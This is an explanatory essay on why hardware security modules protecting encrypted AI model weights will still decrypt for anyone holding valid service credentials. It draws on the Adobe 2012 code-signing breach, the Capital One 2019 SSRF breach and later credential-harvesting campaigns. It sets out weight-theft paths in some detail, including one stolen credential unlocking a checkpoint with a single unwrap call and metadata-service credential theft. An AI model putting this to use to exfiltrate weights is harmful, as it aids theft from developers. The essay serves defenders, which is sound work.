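# Why a hardware security module will decrypt model weights for anyone with valid credentials

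## Root keys, data keys and the request to unwrap

An AI model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and a checkpoint is a saved copy of them in an ordinary, often very large, file. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run or retrain the model without asking the developer. Developers and hosting companies therefore encrypt checkpoints in storage, so that they can guard a short key instead of a huge file. The usual advice is to keep that key in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that stores keys, performs operations with them on request, and is designed not to release them in readable form. A cloud key management service (KMS) sells customers the use of a fleet of HSMs through a web interface, with access rules and logs.

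*Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) recommends encrypting model weights at rest and storing the keys in an HSM "for later on-demand decryption". The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote it with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the FBI and the cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance is for organizations that run models somebody else developed, especially in high-threat settings, and it points to separate guidelines for the development stage. The storage arrangement is the same whether an organization develops a model or runs somebody else's.

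Nobody can serve a model from encrypted weights, so some program must be able to get them decrypted whenever a server starts, usually with no person present. The safety of the weights therefore depends on which programs can request decryption and who can impersonate those programs.

### What an HSM guarantees and what its certificate covers

Amazon Web Services (AWS) publishes a fairly full account of its KMS, which makes it a convenient example. The long-lived key in the HSM is the root key, which AWS calls a KMS key. According to AWS, the root key's plaintext exists only inside the HSMs and only while in use. At other times AWS stores the key encrypted, and no call to the service returns it. However, AWS copies a "multi-Region" root key from an HSM in one region to an HSM in another, and a customer who generates a root key elsewhere and imports it remains responsible for any copies that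 exist outside.

Stealing the device gains a thief very little. The HSMs in AWS KMS hold their secrets in volatile memory and lose them on shutdown or reset, according to *A Machine-Checked Proof of Security for AWS Key Management Service* (Almeida, Barbosa and colleagues, 2019). AWS says that administrative actions on the HSMs require several Amazon employees acting together, which also makes insider attacks harder.

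Buyers who want more than the maker's assurance look for a certificate under FIPS 140-3, the US government standard for cryptographic modules. The standard, *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (Cooper and Schaffer, 2019), sets four increasingly strict levels and covers areas including the module's interfaces, roles and authentication, physical security, secret key management, self-tests, and resistance to non-invasive attacks (which extract secrets without opening the case, for instance by measuring power consumption).

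*Revised Draft FIPS 140-3* (2009), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the security levels more plainly than the final standard, which takes its requirements from the international standard ISO/IEC 19790. In the draft, Level 2 requires seals or coatings that show tampering, and operators must authenticate by role. Level 3 requires mechanisms with a high probability of detecting and responding to a physical intrusion, such as circuitry that erases the plaintext keys when someone opens the cover. It also requires the module to establish the identity of the individual operator. The draft never came into force, so it is useful for understanding the purpose of the levels but should not be used in place of the tests that laboratories run today.

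The AWS modules held Level 2 under the older FIPS 140-2 from 2017 and reached Level 3 in May 2023 (AWS, 2023). The security policy for validation under FIPS 140-3 lists the module at Level 3 overall and in both authentication and physical security (AWS, 2024).

Such a certificate shows that the module passed conformance testing. According to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025), an accredited laboratory tests the module against the requirements, a joint US and Canadian authority reviews the laboratory's report, and the buyer has to determine whether the module suits their own application and threats. None of this concerns the requests that a customer's programs will later send. NIST warned in the 2009 draft that conformance does not ensure secure use of the module and that a validated module does not make the surrounding system secure.

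To meet the authentication requirement, a Level 3 module checks that an operator has presented the right proof of identity and may perform the requested service. It cannot check whether the person presenting the proof is its rightful owner, or what that person wants the result for. Cloud services add a further layer. At AWS, a customer's server sends its request to a web-facing host in front of the HSMs, and AWS authenticates and authorizes the request through Identity and Access Management (IAM), the system of credentials and policies that governs every other AWS service as well. IAM lies outside the module that the laboratory tested. An HSM can therefore meet every requirement of its certificate while a thief with a valid credential uses it to decrypt data.

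### Encrypting the checkpoint

An HSM is a poor tool for encrypting a large file directly. A symmetric root key in AWS KMS encrypts at most 4,096 bytes per call, according to the consultancy Encryption Consulting, and the data has to travel to the service and back. Engineers get round this with envelope encryption, in which a data key encrypts the file and the root key encrypts the data key. Encrypting the data key is called wrapping it, and decrypting it is called unwrapping it. AWS and the security firm Trail of Bits, in *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves*, describe essentially the same procedure. For a checkpoint, with *K* for the root key, *D* for the data key and *W* for the weights, the steps are as follows.

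1. The program that saves the checkpoint calls the KMS operation GenerateDataKey and names the root key *K*. The service generates a random data key *D* and returns it in two forms, once in plaintext and once wrapped: *E* = Encrypt(*K*, *D*). The service keeps no copy of *D*.
2. The program encrypts the weights on its own machine: *C* = Encrypt(*D*, *W*).
3. It erases the plaintext *D* from memory.
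4. It stores *C* and *E* together. The wrapped key needs no hiding place of its own, because nobody can get *D* out of *E* without the use of *K*.

The HSMs encrypt with AES-GCM and 256-bit keys. AES-GCM attaches an authentication tag to the ciphertext, so decryption fails if anyone has altered it. AWS derives a separate key from *K* for each such encryption, so *K* never encrypts *D* directly, but a thief who can get the HSMs to use *K* can still recover *D*. The program can choose its own cipher for the large file and would commonly choose AES-GCM too.

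The arrangement is popular because local encryption is fast and a developer can move a checkpoint to a different root key by re-encrypting only the short data key. It also makes theft easier, because a thief who has the encrypted file needs only the unwrapped data key, a few bytes long, to decrypt all of it.

### Loading it again

When a server starts up to run the model, it reads *C* and *E* from storage. It then calls the KMS operation Decrypt, sending *E* and proving its identity with a service credential, a secret or token that identifies a program as a particular principal. (A principal is any identity that access rules can name, such as a person, a server role or a service.) The request travels over an encrypted connection to a KMS host. AWS checks the credential and then the access rules, including the key policy, which lists who may use this root key. If the request passes, an HSM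 decrypts *E* with *K*, and KMS returns the plaintext *D*. The server uses *D* to decrypt *C* into its memory, then passes the weights to the processors that run the model.

The HSM has no further role once it sends the reply. According to AWS's documentation, the purpose of a data key is that the customer can export it from the service and use it in a local application. The root key's protections do not cover *D* or the weights, and the weights stay in plaintext in the server's memory for as long as the model runs.

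Suppose a developer has encrypted a 1 TB (10¹² bytes) checkpoint under one 32-byte data key. If the HSMs had to decrypt the file themselves, 4,096 bytes at a time, each load would take 244,140,625 calls. That would be far too slow for the developer, but a theft would be just as slow, and an alert operator could cut it off while most of the model was still encrypted. With envelope encryption, a load takes one call. The HSM handles only 32 bytes, about one part in 31 billion of the file, and software does the rest on any machine that has *C* and *D*. The software decrypts the file in pieces, because AES-GCM has a limit of roughly 64 GB per message, but the pieces need no further calls, so the operator cannot cut off a theft partway through.

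Splitting the checkpoint into separately encrypted files adds little protection. If the developer stores it as 1,000 files of 1 GB, each with its own data key, loading or stealing the model takes 1,000 unwrap calls, but one credential authorizes them all. AWS limits the number of calls per second to keep the service responsive for everybody. A limit that lets an honest server load the model in reasonable time also lets an impostor do so.

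Each call also leaves a record in CloudTrail, the AWS activity log, so the single-key case leaves one record. If the thief used the server's own credential, that record shows the same principal making the same call as at every ordinary restart. An odd hour or an unfamiliar network address may still reveal the theft, but by then the thief has the key.

### The two things a thief needs

To steal the weights from storage, a thief needs the encrypted file, the wrapped key stored beside it, and one successful unwrap, but not the root key.

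For archived releases, NSA and its partners recommend keeping the keys in a separate vault or HSM, so that nobody who reaches the encrypted model finds the keys in the same place. This works well against someone who has broken into only the storage system or stolen a disk or backup. It does much less against someone who controls a server that loads the model, because that server must have permission both to read the file and to have the key unwrapped. The agencies also recommend that developers and operators restrict access to the weights to a small set of privileged users under two-person control, meaning that no one can act alone. That rule is suitable when an engineer wants to copy a checkpoint, but it is harder to apply when a server restarts at three in the morning and has to be back in service within minutes.

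An intruder on a server that is already running the model may not need the unwrap, since the plaintext weights are in memory. Designers address this with enclaves, which are isolated environments meant to prevent the host machine's software from reading their memory, and with attestation, a signed statement of what code an enclave is running. A KMS can make the release of a key conditional on that statement.

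It is hard to recover from a stolen credential. Revoking it stops further unwraps, which helps if the thief has not yet made one. Trail of Bits points out that rotating a compromised root key leaves the data keys under it decryptable. If the thief already has *D* and a copy of *C*, re-encrypting the developer's checkpoints does not make the stolen copy unreadable.

### Decryption oracles, deliberate and accidental

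A decryption oracle returns decrypted results to callers who do not hold the key. Every KMS is a decryption oracle by design, and its access rules determine which callers can use it.

Cryptographers also often use the word "oracle" for a flaw called a padding oracle. A system with this flaw reveals, through an error message or a difference in response time, whether a submitted ciphertext decrypts to something with well-formed padding, the filler that brings a message up to the cipher's block length. The system returns no plaintext, but an attacker can alter the ciphertext, watch the reaction, and work out the plaintext with up to 256 attempts per byte. Authenticated encryption such as AES-GCM prevents this because the system then rejects every altered ciphertext in the same way, so the attacker learns nothing from the rejections. It doesn't protect against a stolen credential, because the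 thief submits the wrapped key exactly as the developer stored it and receives the whole plaintext in a single reply.

The standard definition of security against chosen-ciphertext attacks gives the attacker a decryption oracle, which decrypts any ciphertext except the one under attack. Decrypting that one would let the attacker win immediately against any cipher, and this is the request a thief with a valid credential makes to the hardware security module.

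The same gap limits what a security proof for a KMS shows. Almeida and colleagues, several of whom worked at AWS, studied the protocol that manages the top-level keys of AWS KMS, which protect customers' root keys. Using a proof assistant that checks each step by machine, they showed that an attacker cannot tell the protocol from an ideal encryption service except with negligible probability. The attacker can bring rogue HSMs into the system and tamper with messages between its parts, but the result assumes that any quorum of human operators includes at least one honest person. The bound on the attacker's chances adds up the chances of forging a signature, breaking the authenticated encryption, finding a hash collision and a few similar terms, but it has no term for a stolen customer credential.

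Almeida and colleagues measure the real service against an ideal one, which keeps a table of ciphertexts and messages and looks up the message on request. The ideal service's ciphertexts are encryptions of zeros, so they contain no information about the data except its length, but a caller who presents the right ciphertext still gets the message. This is not a defect in the proof, because answering such calls is the service's function, and better cryptography inside the service cannot prevent it. Who may call depends on the customer's access rules, which the theorem does not cover.

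### Theft and abuse

Ryan Hurst makes the general argument in *HSMs Largely Protect Keys from Theft Rather Than Abuse*, on his blog Unmitigated Risk. He writes that HSMs move keys into a different security domain from the code that uses them, but that code still has to authenticate, with credentials or shared secrets that automated build systems often push onto the machines. These secrets commonly sit in files and environment variables, and their owners seldom change them. An attacker who gets code running on such a machine can use any key the credential opens, and can also copy the credential to use later from anywhere with a network path to the HSM. Hurst adds that HSMs have so little information about the calling program that their audit records are of little use for spotting misuse.

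Hurst offers a practitioner's judgement without measurements, and part of it applies more to bare HSMs than to a cloud KMS. A KMS can distinguish many principals, give each its own permissions, and record the use of each key, which goes somewhat beyond the simple access model he criticizes. But his central claim still applies in the cloud. He notes that cloud HSMs often accept a simple API key, where older installations required smart cards or other credentials bound to the person or program using the key.

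Preventing an attacker from stealing a root key, even if they can still abuse it, is arguably a large gain. Someone who steals the key can decrypt everything under it, offline and permanently, whereas someone who abuses it needs continued access, leaves records, and can no longer use the key once the owner revokes the credential. This argument is strong for many uses of an HSM. Hurst's examples of a good fit are a certificate authority's root key and the key to a cryptocurrency wallet, which must last for years and which their owners seldom change.

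This answer fits model weights badly. They are a single secret that does not change after release, and a thief needs to decrypt them only once, so the limits that make misuse of a key less harmful than its theft mostly take effect after the damage is done. Programs also use a deployed model's root key regularly, from as many servers as it takes to meet demand. The HSM still prevents someone who steals one checkpoint from getting the others, unless the same credential opens those too, and it prevents a thief who has the files but no credential from decrypting them.

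Hurst proposes rotating credentials automatically, so that a stolen one soon stops working. This helps most against an attacker who copies a credential to use later. An attacker already on the server can make the single unwrap call before the next rotation. Hurst also proposes authenticating the requesting program with evidence of what it is. This addresses the problem more directly, because a copied secret would no longer be enough to obtain the data key.

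## Adobe, 2012: the key stayed in the HSM and signed malware

In July 2012, intruders obtained valid Adobe signatures on malicious files. Adobe's investigators concluded that the private key had never left its HSM. The key was used only to sign programs, but HSMs that sign and HSMs that unwrap data keys both carry out requests from any program with the right permission.

Software companies sign their programs so that other people's computers can tell who published them. The company keeps a private key, and a certificate authority (VeriSign, in Adobe's case) issues a certificate that ties the matching public key to the company's name. To sign a program, the company computes a short digest of the file and signs the digest with the private key. Windows can then check the signature with the public key. Malware with a valid signature can get past barriers that stop unsigned software from installing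 (Zetter, 2012, *Hackers Breached Adobe Server in Order to Sign Their Malware*).

### The signatures and the build server

Adobe's *Security Advisory* (2012) lists three signed files. Someone signed the first, myGeeksmail.dll, at 8:48 pm Pacific time on 25 July. Adobe took it to be a malicious add-on for Microsoft's web server software. The other two were signed 27 seconds apart on the evening of 26 July. They were PwDump7.exe, which extracts password hashes from Windows, and a copy of the OpenSSL cryptographic library that it uses. Some press accounts, including Zetter's, date all the signatures to 26 July.

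Adobe learned of the signed malware on the evening of 12 September, 49 days after the first signature, when a party it did not name sent it samples. According to The Next Web's *Adobe finds a code-signing server has been hacked* (2012), the company shut down its signing infrastructure within minutes. It announced the incident on 27 September, and on 4 October it revoked the certificate for all code signed after 10 July.

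*Adobe certification revocation for October 4th* (Esler, 2012) reproduces the central part of Adobe's account of the break-in. Investigators believed that the intruders first broke into a different Adobe machine and moved from there to a build server, which turns source code into finished programs. The server needed access to the signing service because signing was a step in the build. The intruders submitted their files using the standard protocol for genuine Adobe software, and the service signed them.

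Dave Aitel, a security specialist, wrote on a mailing list that the attackers knew Adobe well enough to find and use its custom signing interface (Aitel (2012), in *Code signing FTW!*). That suggests some skill, although a build server that regularly requests signatures presumably contains working examples of such requests.

Adobe admitted that the build server's configuration did not meet the company's own standard for such machines, and that the process for granting the server access to the signing service did not catch this. When it announced the incident, Adobe was still investigating why.

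Adobe had otherwise limited the build server's permissions. The server could request signatures but had no other rights over keys or certificates. Its account could read the source code of only one product, which was not Flash Player, Adobe Reader, Shockwave Player or Adobe AIR. Adobe reviewed every change to that code and found none made by the server's account.

Permission to request signatures had a much broader effect than permission to read code. A reader who commented on Esler's post had found the same certificate on Flash Player installers released in June 2012. An intruder on a server with no access to Flash Player's source could therefore get a file signed as coming from the same publisher as Flash Player. A similar mistake is easy to make with model weights. If one root key covers every checkpoint, even a server role that can only unwrap data keys under that root key can open all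 of them.

### What the HSM gained Adobe

An Adobe spokesperson, asked whether anyone had stolen the certificates, answered "Definitely not!", according to SecurityWeek's *Adobe Revoking Code Signing Certificate Used To Sign Malware*. She said Adobe kept the private keys in HSMs in physically secure facilities and had confirmed that nobody extracted the key in question. This is Adobe's finding about its own breach, but it is plausible because intruders who could have files signed on request had little reason to attack the module.

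Because the key was still in the HSM, Adobe could end the misuse by shutting down the service. Zetter contrasts the case with Stuxnet, the malware aimed at Iran's nuclear program, whose makers stole signing certificates from two companies in Taiwan. Thieves who hold a signing key can keep using it on their own machines whatever the owner shuts down, and Microsoft had this problem with a stolen key in 2023. Adobe was able to wait 22 days between learning of the problem and revoking the certificate, which gave customers time to prepare, especially administrators of large Windows networks. The malicious files kept their valid signatures during those weeks, but the intruders could not use the service to sign more.

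Adobe could also revoke the certificate from a chosen date and leave earlier signatures valid, because signatures on programs usually carry a time certified by a separate timestamping service. Adobe chose 10 July without explaining why. Dark Reading's *Adobe Says Its Code Signing Infrastructure Has Been Hacked* (2012) dated the compromise to early July, which would fit. A company whose key has been copied can choose a date too, but it has to work out when the copying happened, and copying may leave no trace. Adobe had a compromised server to examine and evidence linking it to the signatures.

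The damage seems to have been small. *Adobe Cert Used to Sign Malware* (Sean, 2012), a post from the antivirus company F-Secure, reported that none of the Adobe-signed files had turned up among the company's customers. A Microsoft researcher said that telemetry showed only highly targeted use (iTnews, *Adobe revokes all code signed since 10 July*). The Next Web attributed to F-Secure a claim that the certificate had signed over 5,000 pieces of malware, but F-Secure's post does not support this. The post mentions hundreds of thousands of sightings of the OpenSSL library, but describes it as a legitimate, clean file.

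### What the HSM did not prevent

The HSM did not prevent the signatures, and Adobe learned of them from an outsider. A signing module typically receives only a file's digest, a few dozen bytes, so it has no way to distinguish a PDF reader from a password stealer. Adobe said only that it was aware of two malicious utilities, and it could not rule out others.

After a certificate is revoked, computers that check its status can warn about the code before installing it, but the malicious files may still run. When Adobe tested moving its certificate into Windows' store of untrusted certificates, the malicious utilities still ran. Adobe suggested that administrators instead write rules to block the files by their hashes.

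John Pescatore, an editor at the SANS Institute, a security training organization, commented that revoking a certificate matters only if computers check for revocation, and he thought they did not do so meaningfully for SSL, the system that secures websites. Rick Andrews of Symantec objected in *SANS Institute Editorial Comment about CABF* (2012) that Pescatore was confusing SSL with code signing. Andrews was right about the difference, but Adobe's test suggests that Windows did not reliably enforce distrust of signed programs either.

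Revocation from 10 July also invalidated the genuine signatures Adobe had made since that date. The company had to re-sign the affected products and issue updates for its Windows software and three applications that ran on both Windows and the Macintosh.

### The same misuse when the HSM decrypts

If the intruders had instead reached a server with permission to unwrap a model checkpoint's data key, shutting down the service would have stopped further unwraps, just as it stopped further signatures. But there would have been no equivalent to Adobe's next step, revoking the certificate.

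A signature is useful to an attacker only while other people's computers accept it. Each computer that receives the file can check the signature again, and the owner can make that check fail by revoking the certificate. Revocation can work months after the misuse, but only on computers that check. Decryption involves no such check, so the owner cannot intervene once the service has released a data key.

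Late detection therefore does much more harm to a developer protecting weights. Adobe's 49 days without detection were bad, but revoking the certificate afterward still helped. A developer who discovers an unwrap, even after one day, can only investigate and try to protect the other checkpoints.

Misused signatures do not always do less harm in total than a leaked secret. Revocation does not return passwords that a signed tool has already helped to steal, and the victims of signed malware are usually other organizations, possibly a great many of them. Aitel wondered whether the attackers could push a signed copy of the password tool through Adobe Reader's automatic updates, though Adobe reported nothing of the kind. In *Planet Android safe from flaming pwncomet*, a 2013 episode of their security podcast, Gray and Boileau described a similar signing attack on the browser maker Opera, in which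 the intruders also briefly took over its update servers and sent out bogus patches. An attack like that could well hurt more people than the loss of one company's secret, but the owner can still do more about misused signatures after discovering them than about a leaked secret.

Some decrypted data, such as card numbers, can also be made worthless afterwards. In a second breach at Adobe, in September 2013, an intruder "used our systems to decrypt some card numbers", Adobe's chief privacy officer wrote to Hawaii's consumer protection office (Rasmussen (2013)). She said that the intruder had probably also taken encrypted card numbers, and that Adobe could not confirm whether any decrypted ones had left its systems. Adobe later told state attorneys general that it had found no evidence that any had.

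Neither Rasmussen's letter nor the later settlement with the states mentions an HSM, so the incident shows only that an intruder can get a company's own systems to decrypt its data. A bank can cancel a stolen card number, which makes it nearly useless to the thief, but a developer cannot cancel stolen weights. Releasing a newer model may reduce their value, but the stolen copy works as well as before.

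Adobe discovered the decryption by accident. According to the Ohio Attorney General's settlement document, the *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance* (2016), an alert on 17 September warned that an application server's hard drive was nearly full. Staff responding to it found the decryption attempt under way, ended it and disconnected the server. The document leaves open whether the decrypted output was filling the drive, but decrypting many separate records takes time, which gave Adobe a chance to interrupt. A single unwrap call would finish too quickly for staff to interrupt it this way.

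### What Adobe changed

After the signing incident, Adobe built an interim service in a clean environment to re-sign its products while it prepared a permanent replacement. CRN's *Adobe Signing Certificates Commandeered For Malicious Utilities* reported that people checked every file. SecurityWeek called this "offline human verification", meant to ensure that each file was a valid Adobe product. According to Gray and Boileau, code signing was not part of Brad Arkin's job when he led product security in 2012, but it was by the time he was chief security officer in 2013.

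Human review is a strong safeguard for code signing because the reviewer can inspect the file itself. A reviewer who sees a password-extraction tool in the queue knows that it isn't an Adobe product, whichever server sent it. The review also happens offline, where an intruder on the build server can't interfere. It takes time, but a company can usually delay a software release by a few hours.

The same check would do much less for an unwrap request, because the intruder submits the genuine wrapped key and a reviewer would find nothing wrong with it. The reviewer would have to use information outside the request to establish who was asking and whether a server was really starting up. As with two-person control, that may be feasible for a rare checkpoint export but hardly for routine restarts.

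Adobe's changes after the 2013 breach included two-factor authentication on the affected servers, more monitoring, and tokenization of the card numbers it processed through its website. Tokenization replaces a card number with a stand-in value, so a server that only needs to refer to the card doesn't have to store the number. Tokenization can't protect model weights in the same way, because a server needs the actual weights to run the model.

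*Subscriber Private Key verification*, part of the rules of the CA/Browser Forum, a standards body of certificate authorities and browser makers, has required authorities since 1 June 2023 to ensure that customers generate, store and use code-signing keys in hardware modules. Adobe already had this protection in 2012. It guards against key thefts like the ones behind Stuxnet, but it would not have stopped the signing at Adobe. *Private key storage for Signing Services*, another part of the rules, comes closer to addressing Adobe's weakness because it requires signing services to enforce multi-factor authentication before anyone can access or authorize signing. A second factor that requires a person with a physical token would stop malware on a build server from signing by itself, but it would also stop a model server from decrypting weights unattended.

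## Capital One, 2019: stolen server credentials and automatic decryption

In March 2019 an intruder copied records on about 106 million people from Capital One, a US bank and credit card issuer that kept its data on rented AWS servers. The bank had encrypted the data, but the intruder could read nearly all of it. The intruder seems to have needed only an ordinary command for copying files, whereas the intruders at Adobe had to find a signing service and submit files to it.

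### From the firewall to the files

The most detailed public account is Martini (2019), *Complaint for Violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)*, an FBI agent's sworn statement against a former AWS engineer that draws heavily on Capital One's logs. Martini writes that a misconfigured firewall let outside commands reach one of the bank's servers and run there. The suspect's page on GitHub, a site for sharing code, held a file with three such commands. The first obtained credentials for a role whose name ended in "WAF-Role" (a WAF, or web application firewall, screens traffic to a company's web applications). The second used that role to list the bank's storage folders, which numbered more than 700. The third copied the contents of every folder the role had permission to read. Capital One tried the commands and found that they worked.

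Martini doesn't explain how a command could produce credentials, but Krebs on Security's *What We Can Learn from the Capital One Hack* (2019) does. Every AWS server can query the instance metadata service, an internal address that gives programs information about the server, including current credentials for its role. This spares developers from storing a long-lived password on each machine. In 2019, a program only had to be on the server to use the service. The intruder made the firewall relay requests to the metadata service and pass back the credentials, a technique called server-side request forgery (SSRF).

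AWS replaces these temporary credentials automatically, which is close to the rotation Hurst proposes. It made little difference here because the intruder could request the current ones. Capital One's logs show copying commands from a commercial VPN provider's address, so the storage service accepted the firewall's credentials from a computer outside the bank.

Nobody has publicly explained why a firewall's role could read credit card applications. According to Krebs on Security, the role could list and read every file in any folder. Martini says only that the commands extracted data from "certain of" them. An analyst writing for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, wondered whether somebody had borrowed the role for another purpose or left an old server running. If the access was deliberate, he wrote, a single firewall misconfiguration could bypass every other defence protecting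 the data.

### Four months without detection

The intruder first tried to reach the data on 12 March and copied it on 22 and 23 March. Capital One found out on 17 July, 117 days after the copying began, when a stranger wrote to the address it keeps for security researchers. A month earlier, the same person had received messages from the suspect's Twitter account saying that she wanted to distribute the data. Capital One confirmed the breach on 19 July, and the FBI had arrested the suspect by 29 July.

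The logs contained signs of the theft from the first day. The firewall's role did not normally list storage folders, but on 22 March it did so several times, from addresses that Martini believed belonged to the anonymity network Tor. The files copied that day included one that the role opened at no other time between 1 January and 20 July. An alert on either event might have exposed the intruder within hours.

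Capital One (2019) reported that the breach affected about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada. Most of the records came from credit card applications made between 2005 and early 2019 and included names, addresses, dates of birth and reported incomes. The intruder also obtained credit scores, balances, about 140,000 US Social Security numbers, 80,000 bank account numbers and a million Canadian Social Insurance Numbers. In January 2021, the bank found the Social Security numbers of about 4,700 more people in the stolen files. In a later update, Capital One said that the government believed it had recovered the data and had no evidence that anyone had used it for fraud.

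The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks in the US, fined Capital One $80 million in August 2020. The OCC's *Consent Order* (2020) found that the bank had moved its operations to the cloud in or around 2015 without an effective process for assessing the risks. It also criticized the bank's network security controls, its handling of alerts and an internal audit that missed numerous weaknesses. The order does not mention encryption. Capital One neither admitted nor denied the findings.

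### Server-side encryption

Cloud storage services can unwrap the data key and decrypt the file themselves, so the developer's program doesn't have to. This is called server-side encryption. When a program reads a file from Amazon S3, the AWS storage service, and the customer has chosen a root key in KMS, the steps are as follows.

1. The program asks S3 for the file and proves its identity with its role's credentials.
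2. S3 checks that the role may read the file.
3. S3 sends the file's wrapped data key to KMS on the program's behalf. KMS checks that the role may use the root key, and an HSM unwraps the data key.
4. S3 decrypts the file and sends the plaintext to the program over an encrypted connection.

The program never handles a key, wrapped or unwrapped, so a company can switch encryption on without rewriting its applications. The encryption protects against someone who reaches the stored data without going through S3, for instance by taking a disk from a data center, but someone who requests the data through S3 with the role's credentials receives plaintext.

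S3 also offers a simpler form of encryption in which it manages the keys itself, and it now applies this form to new files by default. Decryption then needs no permission beyond permission to read the file. A company can therefore truthfully say that it encrypts a file at rest even though everyone allowed to read the file gets it in plaintext.

The choice matters a good deal for a checkpoint, as the table shows.

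| Who encrypts the checkpoint | What a role with read permission alone gets | What a role that can also use the root key gets |
|---|---|---|
| The storage service, with keys it manages itself | The plaintext weights | The plaintext weights (it doesn't need the customer's root key) |
| The storage service, with the customer's root key in KMS | A refusal | The plaintext weights |
| The developer's program, before upload | The encrypted weights and the wrapped data key | The same files, and the data key after a separate unwrap request |

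### What is public about Capital One's keys

Capital One said it encrypts its data as standard practice, but that in this incident "the unauthorized access also enabled the decrypting of data." It did not say which encryption system it used, who managed the keys, or whether they were in an HSM. Martini does not mention encryption keys.

The evidence suggests server-side encryption. None of the three commands in the GitHub file was for decrypting anything, and when Capital One tested them, they were enough to extract data. The suspect could evidently read the files, because on 18 June she wrote that they included Social Security numbers with full names and dates of birth. She may still have used a further step that wasn't in the GitHub file, or found a key stored beside the data. In a chat on 27 June she wrote "its all encrypted", but she was talking about archiving files from her own server,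 so she may have meant her own copies.

The stolen access was enough to decrypt the data, whichever method the bank used. If the root key was in AWS KMS, the HSMs worked correctly throughout, since they would have unwrapped data keys for a role that had permission to use them.

### Why the tokenized fields stayed protected

Capital One had also tokenized its most sensitive fields, mainly Social Security numbers and account numbers, using a different method and different keys from those that encrypted the files. The files the intruder decrypted still had stand-in values in those fields, and she would have needed access to the tokenization system to recover the original numbers. The bank said the tokenized data remained protected, so the firewall's role presumably lacked that access.

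The exceptions were numbers that the bank hadn't tokenized. For example, some small businesses had entered a Social Security number where the form asked for an employer identification number, according to a letter to the bank from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2019). The bank's system presumably expected a less sensitive number in that field and stored the Social Security number without tokenizing it.

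Comparing the two countries gives a rough idea of how much tokenization helped. The intruder got Social Security numbers for about 0.14 percent of the Americans affected and Social Insurance Numbers for roughly 17 percent of the Canadians. Capital One did not explain the difference in its statement, but most likely it had not tokenized many of the Canadian numbers.

Developers can't tokenize model weights, so they have to get the same benefit by dividing permissions.

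### Separating the right to read from the right to decrypt

Encryption protects data from someone with a stolen credential only if the credential's account or role lacks either permission to read the file or permission to decrypt it. At Capital One, the firewall's role evidently had both permissions.

Many programs that handle checkpoints, such as backup jobs and jobs that replicate files between regions, only copy the files and don't need the plaintext. With server-side encryption, these jobs still need permission to use the root key, because S3 decrypts a file before handing it over. If the developer's program encrypts the checkpoint before uploading it, the backup job can copy the encrypted file without that permission, and a thief with the job's credentials gets a file they can't open.

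This is a good reason to encrypt weights before upload, though the developer then has to maintain the encryption and decryption code. A mistake with the wrapped keys could make a checkpoint unreadable even to its owner.

A server that runs the model is harder to protect, because it must end up with the plaintext weights. A developer can still have one role fetch the encrypted checkpoint and another get the data key unwrapped. Someone who tricks a program into revealing one role's credentials could then get the checkpoint or the key, but not both. An intruder with full control of the server could probably get both, or could copy the weights from memory.

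Developers can limit the damage more simply by giving each server's role access to only one model. Capital One's firewall role could list more than 700 folders, though it presumably needed very few. AWS's chief security officer, Stephen Schmidt, wrote that the permissions were "likely broader than intended".

### The metadata service since 2019

Schmidt made that remark in a letter to Senator Ron Wyden, which CRN's *Senators Urge FTC Probe On ‘Defective’ AWS Cloud Services* quotes. He wrote that AWS believed the intruder had used SSRF but that it "was not the primary factor", because someone who had got through the firewall could have reached the data in other ways. Wyden and Warren disagreed and asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate. They said Google had required protection against such attacks since 2013 and Microsoft since 2017, and that security experts had discussed Amazon's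 lack of it for five years. An AWS spokesperson called their letter "baseless".

Both sides have a point. Capital One set the broad permissions that determined how much the intruder could take. But AWS designed the service that supplied the credentials, and a simple safeguard in that service would have protected every customer with a similar firewall mistake.

AWS added such a safeguard in November 2019 with IMDSv2, a second version of the metadata service. A program must first request a session token, using a type of web request that attackers can seldom forge through another program, and then attach the token to each later request. A typical SSRF attack fails because the attacker controls little beyond the address the program contacts. IMDSv2 would probably have blocked the method used at Capital One.

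AWS left the older version available, however, and some customers still allow it. In April 2026, researchers at Cisco Talos, a threat intelligence group, advised administrators to enable IMDSv2, according to *Проблема React2Shell используется для автоматической кражи учетных данных* (2026), an article in the Russian security magazine Xakep.

IMDSv2 gives much less protection against an attacker who can run code on the server, since that code can request a token just as legitimate programs do. It may still help if the attacker's code is confined to a container, an isolated package in which many applications run, because by default AWS doesn't let the reply carrying the token travel beyond the server itself. Owners sometimes relax that setting so that their containers can use the metadata service. The 2026 Hugging Face breach also involved node credentials, which belong to the machine that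 runs the containers.

### How often thieves obtain server credentials

The campaign that prompted Talos's advice exploited React2Shell, a flaw disclosed in late 2025 in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. The flaw lets an attacker run programs on a vulnerable server without logging in. The attackers left their control panel open to the internet, and Talos found 766 servers there that had been compromised in a single day. The attackers' script collected passwords, AWS keys and credentials from the metadata services of AWS, Google and Microsoft. Cisco Talos' *UAT-10608* also lists keys to AI platforms, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the theft ran without human attention once a scanner had picked a target.

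Underhill (2025), in *59K Servers Hacked in 48 Hours*, described a larger operation that broke into more than 59,000 servers in under two days to harvest cloud credentials. Another larger operation, which researchers named Bissa scanner, made more than 900 successful break-ins through React2Shell, according to iTnews' *Attacker embeds Claude Code in mass credential harvesting op* (2026). Its operator used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, to understand and repair the attack software. The researchers thought the operator's own tools did the scanning and exploitation.

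The most recent campaign, React2Keys, ran from 9 to 19 November 2026. The security firm CloudSEK reported that the attackers took more than 50,000 credentials from around 19,000 servers (Fadilpašić, *An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers*, 1 December 2026). The attackers used their victims' paid AI subscriptions and cloud accounts to find and attack more servers, according to Mint's *Hackers steal over 50,000 AI, cloud, access keys in 10 days* (2026). They also checked six public records of new website certificates every three minutes, so a new site could become a target within minutes. A developer who puts a model behind a new website may have very little time to correct a mistake.

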